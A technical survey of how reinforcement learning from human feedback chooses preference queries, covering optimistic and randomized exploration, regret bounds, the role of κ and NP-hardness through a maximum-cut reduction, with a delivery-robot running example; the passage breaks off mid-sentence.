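# Randomized exploration and optimism for choosing preference queries in reinforcement learning from human feedback

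## What is the learner trying to find out, and what is a preference query?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer program to act well by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores everything the program does, and somebody has to write it in advance. This is hard to do well. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, point out that small changes in the reward can produce very different behaviour. A person who could not give a robot's walk a numerical score can often say which of two walks looks better.

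Each answer carries at most one bit of information and takes somebody's time, so it matters a good deal which two behaviours the program (the "learner") shows. The theory of this choice is fairly young. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first analysis of how well such a learner does after a finite number of rounds.

### One round

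The learner acts in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition law. The transition law gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the following protocol. In round t, the learner picks a policy π and a comparator policy π′, and runs each to get trajectories τ and τ′. It may then ask a human, or a stand-in for one, which trajectory is better. This request is a preference query, and the answer is a label y, equal to 1 if the human prefers τ and 0 otherwise. The learner can also skip the query. It cannot choose the trajectories directly, because it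 controls only the policies and the transition law determines what they produce.

### Features and the hidden reward

A comparison of two trajectories gives information about a third only if their rewards are related. This relation usually comes from describing behaviour by d numbers called features. Each state–action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a), and the total features φ(τ) of a trajectory are the sum of these vectors over its steps (with later steps discounted if the process has no fixed end). The reward is linear in the features, with an unknown weight vector θ\*, so the total reward of a trajectory is the inner product ⟨θ\*, φ(τ)⟩.

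For example, a delivery robot's runs might have two features, parcels delivered and collisions, and a human's hidden weights on them might be θ\* = (1, −2). A run with five parcels and one collision has a total reward of 3, and a run with two parcels and no collisions has a total reward of 2.

The value of a policy π is ⟨θ\*, φ(π)⟩, where the feature expectation φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that π produces. The learner is looking for the policy with the highest value, which is slightly easier than finding θ\*. For example, if no policy can change how often the robot collides, the learner doesn't need to know the weight on collisions.

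The Bradley–Terry model connects the hidden reward to the answers:

P(τ preferred to τ′) = σ(⟨θ\*, φ(τ) − φ(τ′)⟩), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For the two robot runs, the reward difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the human picks the better run about 73% of the time. Because the probability depends only on the difference in reward, adding ten points to every trajectory would not change how the human answers.

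The judge's errors are useful because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can infer how far apart two trajectories are from how often the judge gives the "wrong" answer. A perfectly consistent judge would reveal only the order of the trajectories. Since a policy gives a probability distribution over trajectories, that order may not determine which policy is best. Xu and colleagues showed that a unique optimal policy may not exist when preferences are deterministic. Inferring distances from errors depends heavily on the model being right, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues concede that it may not capture the complexity of real human feedback.

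### From answers to an estimate, and how sure to be of it

Suppose the learner has asked some questions. For the k-th one, write x_k = φ(τ_k) − φ(τ′_k) for the feature difference and y_k for the label. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes the observed labels most probable, which means it minimizes

−Σ [ y_k log σ(⟨θ, x_k⟩) + (1 − y_k) log σ(−⟨θ, x_k⟩) ].

This is logistic regression, with feature differences as inputs and labels as outputs. The problem is convex, and standard software solves it quickly. Theorists usually bound the length of θ or add a small penalty on it, so that a few unanimous answers cannot make the estimate diverge.

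How far off might θ̂ be? That depends on which directions the questions have covered, and the design matrix keeps the tally:

V = λI + Σ x_k x_kᵀ,

where λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps V invertible before any data arrive. Say the robot's first 99 comparisons all had the feature difference (1, 0): one extra parcel, equal collisions. With λ = 1, V is then the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The learner has plenty of evidence about parcels and none about collisions.

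The confidence ellipsoid is the set of weight vectors θ that remain plausible, meaning those with ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β. Here ‖x‖_A means √(xᵀAx), a length that counts some directions more than others. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give a radius β for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ\* in all rounds simultaneously. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where V is large and wide in directions where V is small.

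Now take a new comparison with feature difference x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every plausible θ satisfies

|⟨θ − θ̂, x⟩| ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖_V · ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ β‖x‖_{V⁻¹},

and some θ on the edge of the ellipsoid reaches the bound. So ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} measures, up to the factor β, how wrong the predicted reward difference could be. In the robot example it is 0.1 for one extra parcel and 1 for one extra collision, ten times as uncertain. For two policies the corresponding quantity is ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹}, the exploration bonus. V contains no labels, only feature differences, so the learner can work out how uncertain a comparison is before bothering anybody with it.

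### κ, and comparisons that teach little

The radius β hides a nasty constant. Labels inform the learner through the slope of the sigmoid, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the slope fades fast as one side becomes the obvious winner. κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all the reward differences that the assumptions permit. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, write the inverse slope as 2 + e^z + e^−z, which gives these values:

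| Reward difference z | Chance of preferring the better trajectory | Inverse slope 1/σ′(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 |

The largest difference can easily reach 10, for example if rewards lie between −5 and 5 or if a task has ten steps worth up to one point each. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses the first case as its warning.

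The worse trajectory wins about once in 3,000 comparisons when the true gap is 8, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. Telling the two gaps apart takes thousands of labels, nearly all of them identical. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

A near-identical pair is a poor query for a different reason. The feature difference x is close to zero, so the human's choice is close to a coin toss whatever θ\* is. When an option is compared with itself, the uncertainty is exactly zero, as Ben Yahmed and colleagues note, and so is the information. Such pairs can become more common as the learner improves. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, warn that drawing both trajectories from the same policy yields ever more similar pairs as that policy becomes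 more deterministic, so they draw one from the newest policy and one from an older policy. The older policy shouldn't be too bad, though. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that against a weak opponent the new behaviour wins consistently even when it is mediocre.

The design matrix takes account of x but ignores the slope. The proofs therefore assume the worst slope everywhere, which puts a factor of √κ into the radius of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (about 148 for a largest difference of 10). Pacchiano and colleagues had a full factor of κ. For problems with a single choice per round, later bounds are much better. Chen and colleagues obtained the first bound for online RLHF that grows polynomially with the reward range rather than exponentially, and both Ben Yahmed and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues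 confine the exponential factor to terms that matter less as the rounds go on. A κ in a theorem therefore comes partly from preference feedback itself and partly from the algorithm and its proof.

### Three ways of keeping score

Regret is the total value lost while learning. If V\* is the value of the best policy and V^π is the value of policy π (V here denotes value, not the design matrix), then a round that runs π and π′ adds V\* − (V^π + V^π′)/2 to the regret. Both policies count, so pairing a good policy with a terrible one still adds a lot of regret. Some papers leave out the division by two. Suboptimality is V\* − V^π̂, the value lost by the single policy π̂ that the learner returns at the end. Query complexity is the number of labels the learner asked for.

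Low regret and low suboptimality are compatible up to a point. Returning the policy from a randomly chosen round gives an expected loss equal to the average regret per round, so a learner whose average regret shrinks will also end up with a decent policy. Beyond that the two goals pull apart. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied a choice among finitely many options with numerical payoffs, and proved that the smaller the guaranteed regret, the larger the unavoidable error of the final recommendation. A low-regret learner can afford to try each inferior option only about log n times in n rounds. With so few trials its final error shrinks polynomially in n, whereas trying every option equally often makes the error shrink exponentially. (For small or moderate n, the low-regret strategies can still come out ahead.)

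Whether to judge a learner by its regret during learning or by its final choice depends on whether the experiments themselves do harm. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial on severely ill patients, where every bad treatment does harm, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where only the final product matters. The two goals conflict more when feedback is yes/no. Liu and colleagues added low-reward "probe" actions, which lie on the steep part of the sigmoid, to a simulated problem. Methods designed only to make a good final choice kept sampling the probes and needed far fewer rounds than methods designed for low regret, which avoided them. Their learner tried one action at a time. When two trajectories are compared, the slope depends on the gap between their rewards, so two equally poor trajectories can make an excellent query.

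The learner must also trade off regret against the number of labels. The algorithms of Wu and Sun request a label only when the preference is uncertain enough, and the threshold sets this tradeoff. For any β up to 1/2, regret of order T^(1−β) over T rounds requires about T^(2β) labels. Ignoring constants, with T = 10,000 a learner can have regret of about 100 with 10,000 labels, or about 1,000 with 100 labels. A lower bound from earlier work on single-step problems shows that no algorithm can improve these exponents in general.

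The label count has its own column because labels are scarce in practice. Wu and Sun cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following language model. Its training used only about 30,000 instances of human feedback, while the underlying model was trained on an internet-scale dataset. In a simulated pole-balancing task, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues needed at most 150 preference queries, whereas the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline used the true reward 4.9 million times. A program supplied the preferences in that experiment, and the method reduced the number of labels rather than the amount of simulated motion.

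In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their online method for training language models matched an offline method trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. They changed several things at once, so choosing better queries may account for only part of the tenfold gain.

### Planning needs a reward that adds up

After choosing a reward function, the learner still has to find the best policy for that function. The classic method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. At that step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest reward. One step earlier, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, which has already been calculated. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, this takes 200 evaluations. Trying every deterministic policy would mean checking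 2^100 of them, or about 10^30.

The shortcut requires the total reward to be a sum over steps. Otherwise, the best continuation from a state can depend on how the robot got there. For example, if the human gives credit for visiting both floors of a building at least once, the right move on the second floor depends on whether the robot has already been to the first. Pacchiano and colleagues allow trajectory features of this kind, so the best policy may need to remember its whole history. Wu and Sun note that it is unclear how to plan efficiently for such rewards, even with small, finite sets of states and actions.

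Preference labels fit awkwardly with this because they concern a trajectory's total reward. Wu and Sun give the example of a two-step trajectory worth 1 in all. The steps might be worth 1 and 0, or a half each, and the learner could not tell which even if it knew the total exactly. This ambiguity doesn't affect the final choice of policy, since two weight vectors that agree on every difference in total features rank all policies alike. But it rules out the many standard algorithms that rely on observing a reward at each step. Planning still works with linear features, because any weight vector θ assigns ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ to each step, and those numbers add up, so dynamic programming can use them. Larger problems need approximate methods, and theorists call any procedure that takes a reward function and returns a near-optimal policy an RL oracle.

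Optimism, one of the two main rules for choosing what to run next, picks the policy that would be best under the most favourable reward in the confidence ellipsoid. If the policy turns out worse than that reward predicted, the comparison still shrinks the ellipsoid in a direction that affects the choice of policy.

The other rule, randomized exploration, draws a single reward at random, with more spread in the directions where the ellipsoid is wide, and picks the best policy for that reward. The draw is a weight vector θ, so an RL oracle can plan for it like any other reward.

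## How does an optimistic learner choose the pair to compare?

Preference labels carry information only about differences in reward, so an optimistic learner has to look for the plausible reward under which a policy most outperforms some other policy, the comparator π′. The simplest rule fixes π′ in advance, usually as the policy from the previous round.

### The most favourable gain over a comparator

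The learner looks for the policy π and the plausible weight vector θ that together make the gain ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩ as large as possible. For a given policy, let x = φ(π) − φ(π′). By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for the ellipsoid, the most favourable θ raises the gain above its estimate by exactly β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, so

max_θ ⟨θ, x⟩ = ⟨θ̂, x⟩ + β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

The comparator's estimated value is the same whatever π is, so it drops out. The learner therefore picks the policy π that maximizes

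⟨θ̂, φ(π)⟩ + β‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹},

which is the estimated value plus β times the exploration bonus. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe this as maximizing an upper confidence bound on the reward difference.

Take the delivery robot after its 99 comparisons of one extra parcel, when V has diagonal entries 100 and 1. Say that θ̂ = (1, 0), that β = 3, and that the robot has five policies to choose from:

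| Policy | Parcels | Collisions | Estimated gain over π′ | Exploration bonus | Gain + 3 × bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π′ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −5 | 1.12 | −1.6 |

A greedy learner, which ignores the bonus, would run A. In the next round it would compare A with A. If the robot's runs never vary, it would learn nothing from that comparison and keep running A. Under the human's true weights of (1, −2), A is worth 4 and B is worth 5, so the greedy learner would lose one point every round.

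The optimistic learner ranks B and C equally, even though nobody wants a robot that collides more. It has no evidence yet about how the human judges collisions, and comparing either policy with π′ will provide some.

### Why the losses stay small

Let π be the policy that the rule picks, θ̃ the favourable reward that made it look best, and π\* the policy that is really best. As before, x is the feature difference between π and the comparator; let x\* be the same difference for π\*. The loss from running π instead of π\* is

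⟨θ\*, x\*⟩ − ⟨θ\*, x⟩

≤ ⟨θ̃, x⟩ − ⟨θ\*, x⟩

= ⟨θ̃ − θ\*, x⟩

≤ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖_V · ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}

≤ 2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

The first inequality follows from optimism. If θ\* lies in the ellipsoid, the pair (π\*, θ\*) was among the candidates, so the learner's maximum is at least as large as that pair's value. The last line holds because θ̃ and θ\* are each within β of θ̂. For example, if the robot tries C, it loses 4 compared with B, and the bound is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

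So a policy can have a large loss only if the comparison was very uncertain, in which case the learner learns a lot from the label. Regret also includes the comparator's loss, but when the comparator is the previous round's policy, that loss was already counted in the previous round. Total regret is therefore at most the sum of the policies' losses over all rounds, plus half the loss of the first comparator.

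It remains to add up the bonuses. The tool for this is the elliptical potential lemma. Let x₁, …, x_T be any vectors of length at most L in d dimensions, let V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} x_s x_sᵀ, and let λ be at least L². Then

Σ ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)).

The sum has T terms, but the bound grows only with the logarithm of T. The bound holds for any sequence of vectors, even one that an adversary picks.

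Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the lemma by following the determinant of V. For a fixed β, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det V), and each comparison multiplies det V by exactly 1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}. A comparison with a bonus of 1 doubles the determinant, while one with a bonus of 0.1 raises it by 1%. But T vectors of length L can raise the determinant only from λ^d to (λ + TL²/d)^d at most, so there cannot be many doublings. Taking logarithms, and using z ≤ 2 log(1 + z) for z between 0 and 1, gives the lemma. (With a smaller λ, a few early terms can exceed 1. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that these add an amount that does not depend on T.)

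The regret bound involves the bonuses themselves, not their squares. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz turns one into the other:

Σ ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ √(T · Σ ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}) ≤ √(2dT log(1 + TL²/(dλ))).

The simplest case has one feature, λ = 1, and a difference of 1 in every round. Then V_t = t, and the squared bonuses are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Over 10,000 rounds, the squared bonuses add up to about 9.8 and the bonuses to about 199, so the average bonus is about 0.02 per round. The inequalities give upper bounds of 18.4 and 429 on these two sums.

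Multiplying by 2β gives regret of order β√(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With the radius that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use, β grows like √(κd), so the regret is of order d√(κT).

The bonus depends on the average features of two policies, but the learner builds V from one random trajectory of each. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues account for this difference in two steps. First, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so the policies' bonus is at most the expected bonus of their trajectories. Second, a concentration inequality shows that, with high probability, the sum of the expected bonuses is at most twice the sum of the observed bonuses, plus a term that does not grow with T.

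### Two policies that could both be best

In Dueling RL, by Pacchiano and colleagues, the learner chooses both policies anew in each round instead of keeping an old policy as the comparator. Their first algorithm assumes that the learner knows the transition law and can therefore compute φ(π) for any policy π.

The algorithm begins by discarding policies that cannot be the best. It keeps a policy π only if, against every rival π₀,

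⟨θ̂, φ(π) − φ(π₀)⟩ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π₀)‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ 0.

A policy π remains a candidate if no other policy's estimated value exceeds its own by more than the margin of uncertainty. The radius γ is somewhat larger than the ellipsoid's radius because V here uses the policies' expected features instead of the features of the observed trajectories. The best policy always remains a candidate when the confidence set contains the true parameter. Its true value is at least as high as any other policy's, so its estimated value can be lower by at most the margin.

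From the surviving set, the learner picks the two policies with the largest bonus ‖φ(π) − φ(π₀)‖_{V⁻¹}, runs both, and asks for a label.

With γ = 3, the robot discards π′, because A delivers one more parcel with the same number of collisions and the robot is no longer uncertain about parcels. It also discards D, which delivers six fewer parcels than A. Of the remaining A, B and C, the most uncertain pair is B and C, which differ by two collisions and have a bonus of 2, twice that of any comparison with π′ in the table except D's. The robot therefore asks for a comparison of B and C, which the earlier rule could not choose between.

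The regret argument needs a small change. For either chosen policy π, the estimated gap to π\* is at most γ‖φ(π\*) − φ(π)‖_{V⁻¹}, because π survived. The error in that estimate has the same bound, so π loses at most 2γ‖φ(π\*) − φ(π)‖_{V⁻¹}. Since π\* also survived and the learner picked the most uncertain surviving pair, this loss is at most 2γ times the chosen pair's bonus. The round's regret is therefore again at most twice the radius times the bonus, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the bonuses over all rounds.

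For a known transition law, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

R_T ≤ (4κb_T + 2α_T) · √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd))).

Here B bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector, and b_T and α_T both grow like √(d log T). The regret is therefore of order κd√T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states and actions. The theorem as stated has a factor of κ, although the paper's abstract omits it and a remark after the theorem has only √κ.

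When the transition law is unknown, the learner can only estimate φ(π), by simulating π in a model fitted to the transitions seen so far. The second algorithm adds a further bonus for each state–action pair that a policy is likely to visit. This bonus shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state. It enters both the test for survival and the choice of the pair, so the learner may pick a pair partly because it leads somewhere unfamiliar. For trajectories of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is of order

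κd√T + H^(3/2)·√(SAdTH) + HS·√(AdTH),

again up to logarithms. The first term is the price of learning the reward from preferences, and the other two are the price of learning how the world moves. Which is larger depends on the problem. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and two features, each of the last two terms is about 630√T. The first is about 44√T if the largest reward difference is 3, and about 44,000√T if it is 10.

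Both theorems assume that the learner can compute the surviving set and find the most uncertain pair in it. The search covers all policies, including those that depend on the whole history, and is hard in general.

### Preferences without a linear reward

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, keep the two steps of Dueling RL but do without its linear reward or any other. They assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is some function f(τ, τ′) in a known class, and that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

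When there is no weight vector, the learner uses a confidence set of functions instead of an ellipsoid. It fits f to the labels by least squares and keeps every function in the class whose predictions on past pairs are close enough to those of the fitted function. The bonus of a new pair is the largest disagreement between two functions in this set. With linear preferences and an ellipsoidal set, this bonus reduces to 2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. The learner then discards every policy that some rival beats more than half the time even after adding the bonuses in its favor, and runs the pair of remaining policies with the largest total bonus.

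Chen and colleagues replace the dimension d in the regret bound with the Eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each pair, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but differ noticeably on that one. For linear functions of d features, the Eluder dimension is d up to a logarithmic factor.

Over K rounds, the regret is at most of order

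√(d_P·H·K·log N_P) + √(d_T·K·log N_T),

where d_P and d_T are the Eluder dimensions of the classes for transitions and preferences, and N_P and N_T count how many functions it takes to approximate each class closely. In the linear case this matches their lower bound except for logarithms and a factor of √H, which they suspect is an artefact of the proof.

κ does not appear explicitly in this bound, but it enters through the Eluder dimension if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound on that dimension contains the square of the ratio between the sigmoid's steepest and flattest slopes. That ratio is κ/4, and the regret bound takes the square root of the dimension, so it includes a factor of κ. Chen and colleagues also define regret differently, as how far π\*'s probability of beating the chosen policy exceeds 1/2. This excess can never be more than 1/2, so a policy that earns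 10 points less reward than π\* in every run adds almost the same regret as one that earns 100 points less.

They also let the learner run n policies per round and receive a label for every pair among them. The learner picks the set of n policies with the largest total bonus over all pairs. For a given number of trajectories, this reduces the preference term of the regret by a factor of about √n but requires n − 1 times as many labels. It therefore suits settings where trajectories are hard to collect and labels are easy to get, as may happen with real robots.

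Chen and colleagues concede that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. Its guarantee assumes an exact search over policies and, inside that search, over pairs of functions.

### Choosing every pair before the first label

If only the final policy matters, the learner has no reason to avoid bad policies along the way. It can skip the test for survival and choose, from all policies, the pair that maximizes

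‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹}.

In the robot example, this rule picks B and D because the five missing parcels raise the bonus from 2 to 2.06. Running D is a waste for the human, since it delivers nothing and collides twice.

Since V contains no labels, the learner can plan the whole series of comparisons in advance. REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, does this. It first explores without human feedback and fits a model of the transitions. Next, it picks N pairs of policies one after another, each time adding the pair's expected feature difference to V as if the comparison had already taken place. It then runs the policies and sends all N pairs of trajectories to the human at once. Finally, it estimates θ̂ and returns the best policy under that estimate.

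This way, people don't have to wait for the program to train between questions. The trajectories can also be reused with another judge whose weights differ, as long as the same features describe what both judges care about.

The returned policy π̂ is the best one for θ̂, so its suboptimality is at most ⟨θ\* − θ̂, φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)⟩, which is at most the estimation error ‖θ\* − θ̂‖_V times the bonus of the pair π\* and π̂. The learner chose the pair with the largest bonus in every round, and bonuses never increase as V grows, so every pair's final bonus is at most the average of the N chosen pairs' bonuses when they were chosen. By the elliptical potential lemma, that average is at most √(2d log(1 + N/d)/N).

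Schlaginhaufen and colleagues class this rule as optimism for pure exploration, while Zhan and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't use optimism. They disagree only about the term. The rule uses the same bonus, but the choice of pair doesn't depend on a favourable reward.

REGIME needs about κ²d²/ε² labels to get within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithms, the horizon and the sizes of the features and weights. The number of states and actions affects only how many trajectories it must run. Zhan and colleagues calculate that Dueling RL with unknown transitions would need about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs, each with a label. With 1,000 states, two actions, two features and a largest reward difference of 3, S²Ad is four million and κ²d² is about 2,000. These are upper bounds, though, so Dueling RL may well need fewer labels.

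Because of the factor κ², raising the largest reward difference from 3 to 5 multiplies the number of labels by about 46. Zhan and colleagues therefore propose a variant in which the human compares two actions in the same state instead of two whole trajectories. The relevant range is then the most reward a single wrong action can lose if all later actions are optimal, which is often far less than the range of total rewards. However, the human has to judge each action by what it would lead to under the best policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

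REGIME still has to find the most uncertain pair of policies N times, and its guarantee assumes that it succeeds each time. Zhan and colleagues say that this step takes most of the computation, and they suggest using gradient ascent, which describes each policy by adjustable parameters, such as those of a neural network, and changes them little by little in the direction that increases the bonus. Each coordinate of φ(π) is the value of π under a reward equal to a single feature, so standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate the gradient. But gradient ascent may stop at a pair that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

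## Why is the optimistic choice hard to compute?

The guarantees for optimistic learners rely on an exact search for the best pair of policies. This search is NP-hard, so it probably has no fast algorithm.

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would yield a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick algorithm, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP. The usual proof that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow. Small instances are manageable, and many large ones are easy.

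### A convex function with many peaks

We can describe each policy in the search by its occupancy measure μ, which lists the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h, for every s, a and h. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, μ has 200 entries. The feature expectation φ(π) is the sum of the vectors φ(s, a), each weighted by its probability in μ, so it is linear in μ.

The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a region with flat sides like a cube but usually in many more dimensions. Linear constraints define this region. No probability can be negative, and the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability flowing into it from the previous step. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. In the example, there are up to 2^100 corners, and so up to about 10^60 pairs of corners.

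A search can be easy even when the polytope has many corners. For a fixed reward, a policy's value is linear in μ, so any corner that is at least as good as all its neighbours is optimal.

The exploration bonus ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹} is convex because it is the norm of a linear function of μ, so the bonus of a mixture of two policies is at most the average of their bonuses. The estimated value is linear, so adding it keeps the total convex. Like a linear function, a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, but it can have many corners where its value is higher than at all neighbouring corners and still below the maximum.

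The delivery robot gives a small example of this. Policies B and C, with no collisions and two, each have a bonus of 1 over the comparator π′, which has one collision. A policy that picks B or C with equal probability has the same average features as π′, so its bonus is 0. If the estimate changes slightly to θ̂ = (1, −0.1), still with β = 3, the optimistic gain is 3.1 for B and 2.9 for C. A policy that runs C 60% of the time and B otherwise has an optimistic gain of 0.58. From there, running C more often raises the gain to 2.9, while moving towards B first lowers it to 0. Gradient ascent over mixtures of B and C therefore ends at C when it starts from this policy, even though B has the higher gain.

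In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) made the convexity argument for a learner that receives a numerical score for each trajectory. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply the argument to preferences.

### Why bonuses for single steps are easier

Optimistic learners in ordinary reinforcement learning avoid this problem because they observe a reward at every step. They can estimate the reward of each state–action pair separately and add a bonus for pairs they have rarely tried, which gives one number per pair. These numbers add up along a trajectory, and their total is linear in μ, so dynamic programming can maximize it. The extra bonuses that Dueling RL adds for unfamiliar transitions are of the same kind.

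A preference learner could try to imitate this by giving each step its own bonus ‖φ(s, a)‖_{V⁻¹}. By the triangle inequality, the bonus of a whole trajectory is at most the sum of its steps' bonuses, so the learner would still be optimistic, but far too much so. Suppose a task has two steps, with one feature for each, λ = 1, and 100 past comparisons that all had the feature difference (1, 1). For another such comparison, the correct bonus is 0.10, and it keeps shrinking as more labels come in. The per-step bonuses are 0.71 each, or 1.42 together, and their sum never falls below 1.41.

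The learner doesn't know how to divide the total between the two steps, but it doesn't need to as long as they always occur together. If it used per-step bonuses, it would always treat the comparison as uncertain, and the sum of the bonuses over T rounds would grow like T instead of √T. The optimistic choice is therefore hard to compute because feedback on whole trajectories ties the uncertainty about one step to the uncertainty about the others.

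### What "hard in general" leaves open

The usual argument is that an optimistic learner has to maximize a convex function, which is NP-hard in general. This shows only that some convex maximization problems are hard, and others are easy. For example, Hwang, Onn and Rothblum, in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration and Optimization*, studied how to divide vectors into groups so as to maximize a convex function. Their problem includes several well-known NP-hard problems, but they solve it in polynomial time when the number of groups and the dimension of the vectors are fixed. To show that optimistic learners face a hard problem, one has to show that the specific problems they need to solve are hard.

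Efroni and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues both cite the same paper for the general claim. In it, Atamtürk and Gómez (2016), in *Maximizing a class of utility functions over the vertices of a polytope*, look for the corner x of a polytope that maximizes

c·x + g(d·x),

where c and d are given vectors and g is a concave function such as the square root. They prove that this is NP-hard for every strictly concave g.

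The theorem is relevant even though the exploration bonus is convex and g is concave. At a corner whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, each x_i equals its square, so √(d·x) equals √(Σ d_i x_i²), a weighted length of x. When g is the square root, the objective is then an estimated value plus an exploration bonus. The theorem also covers the polytope of paths through a network, and a deterministic policy follows such a path if transitions are deterministic. The citation is therefore closer to reinforcement learning than the phrase "in general" suggests. It still doesn't settle the learner's problem, because the theorem allows c and d to be any vectors, whereas a learner's θ̂ and V must come from comparisons of trajectories.

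### Maximum cut in a chain of decisions

A simple decision process, a chain of H steps with one state per step, closes the gap. At step h the learner chooses +1 or −1, which gives the feature vector e_h or −e_h, where e_h has a 1 in position h and zeros elsewhere. A deterministic policy is a list s of H signs, and its feature expectation is s. If the learner knew θ, planning would be trivial, since the best action at step h is the sign of θ_h.

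The problem to translate is maximum cut, which is known to be NP-hard. Given a graph (a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges), the task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

Let each step of the chain be a node. For every edge between nodes i and j, suppose that the human has already compared two runs that differ only at steps i and j, where one run took +1 both times and the other took −1 both times. The feature difference is 2(e_i + e_j). Summing over the edges gives the design matrix

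V = λI + 4(D + A).

Here D is the diagonal matrix that holds the number of edges at each node, and A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge.

The learner now looks for the pair of policies with the largest bonus. Every coordinate of φ(π) − φ(π′) lies between −2 and 2, and the squared bonus is a convex function of this difference, so it is largest at a corner of the cube [−2, 2]ᵈ. The best pair therefore consists of some policy s and its mirror image −s, which takes the opposite action at every step. The squared bonus of this pair is 4sᵀV⁻¹s, and the learner must find the signs in s that maximize it.

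Take a triangle, with H = 3 and λ = 4. Then V has 12 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, and its inverse has 0.1 on the diagonal and −0.025 elsewhere. These are the squared bonuses of some possible comparisons:

| Feature difference | Squared bonus |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.4 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.6 |
| (2, −2, 0) | 1.0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.6 |
| (2, 2, −2) | 1.4 |

Pairing a policy with its mirror image gives a squared bonus of 0.6 if its three signs are all the same and 1.4 if they are mixed. Past comparisons always changed two steps in the same direction, so the learner is more certain about sums of weights than about differences between them, and the comparison depends on those differences when the signs are mixed.

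The third step's contribution depends on the first two. After (2, 2), a third 2 adds nothing and a −2 adds 0.8. After (−2, −2), a 2 adds 0.8 and a −2 adds nothing. After (2, −2), either adds 0.4. Dynamic programming would have to choose the last action first, but the last step in this chain has only one state, and the best action there depends on the earlier actions. The computer would have to store a separate answer for each history, and the number of histories doubles with every step.

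For any graph, the link with maximum cut comes from the identity

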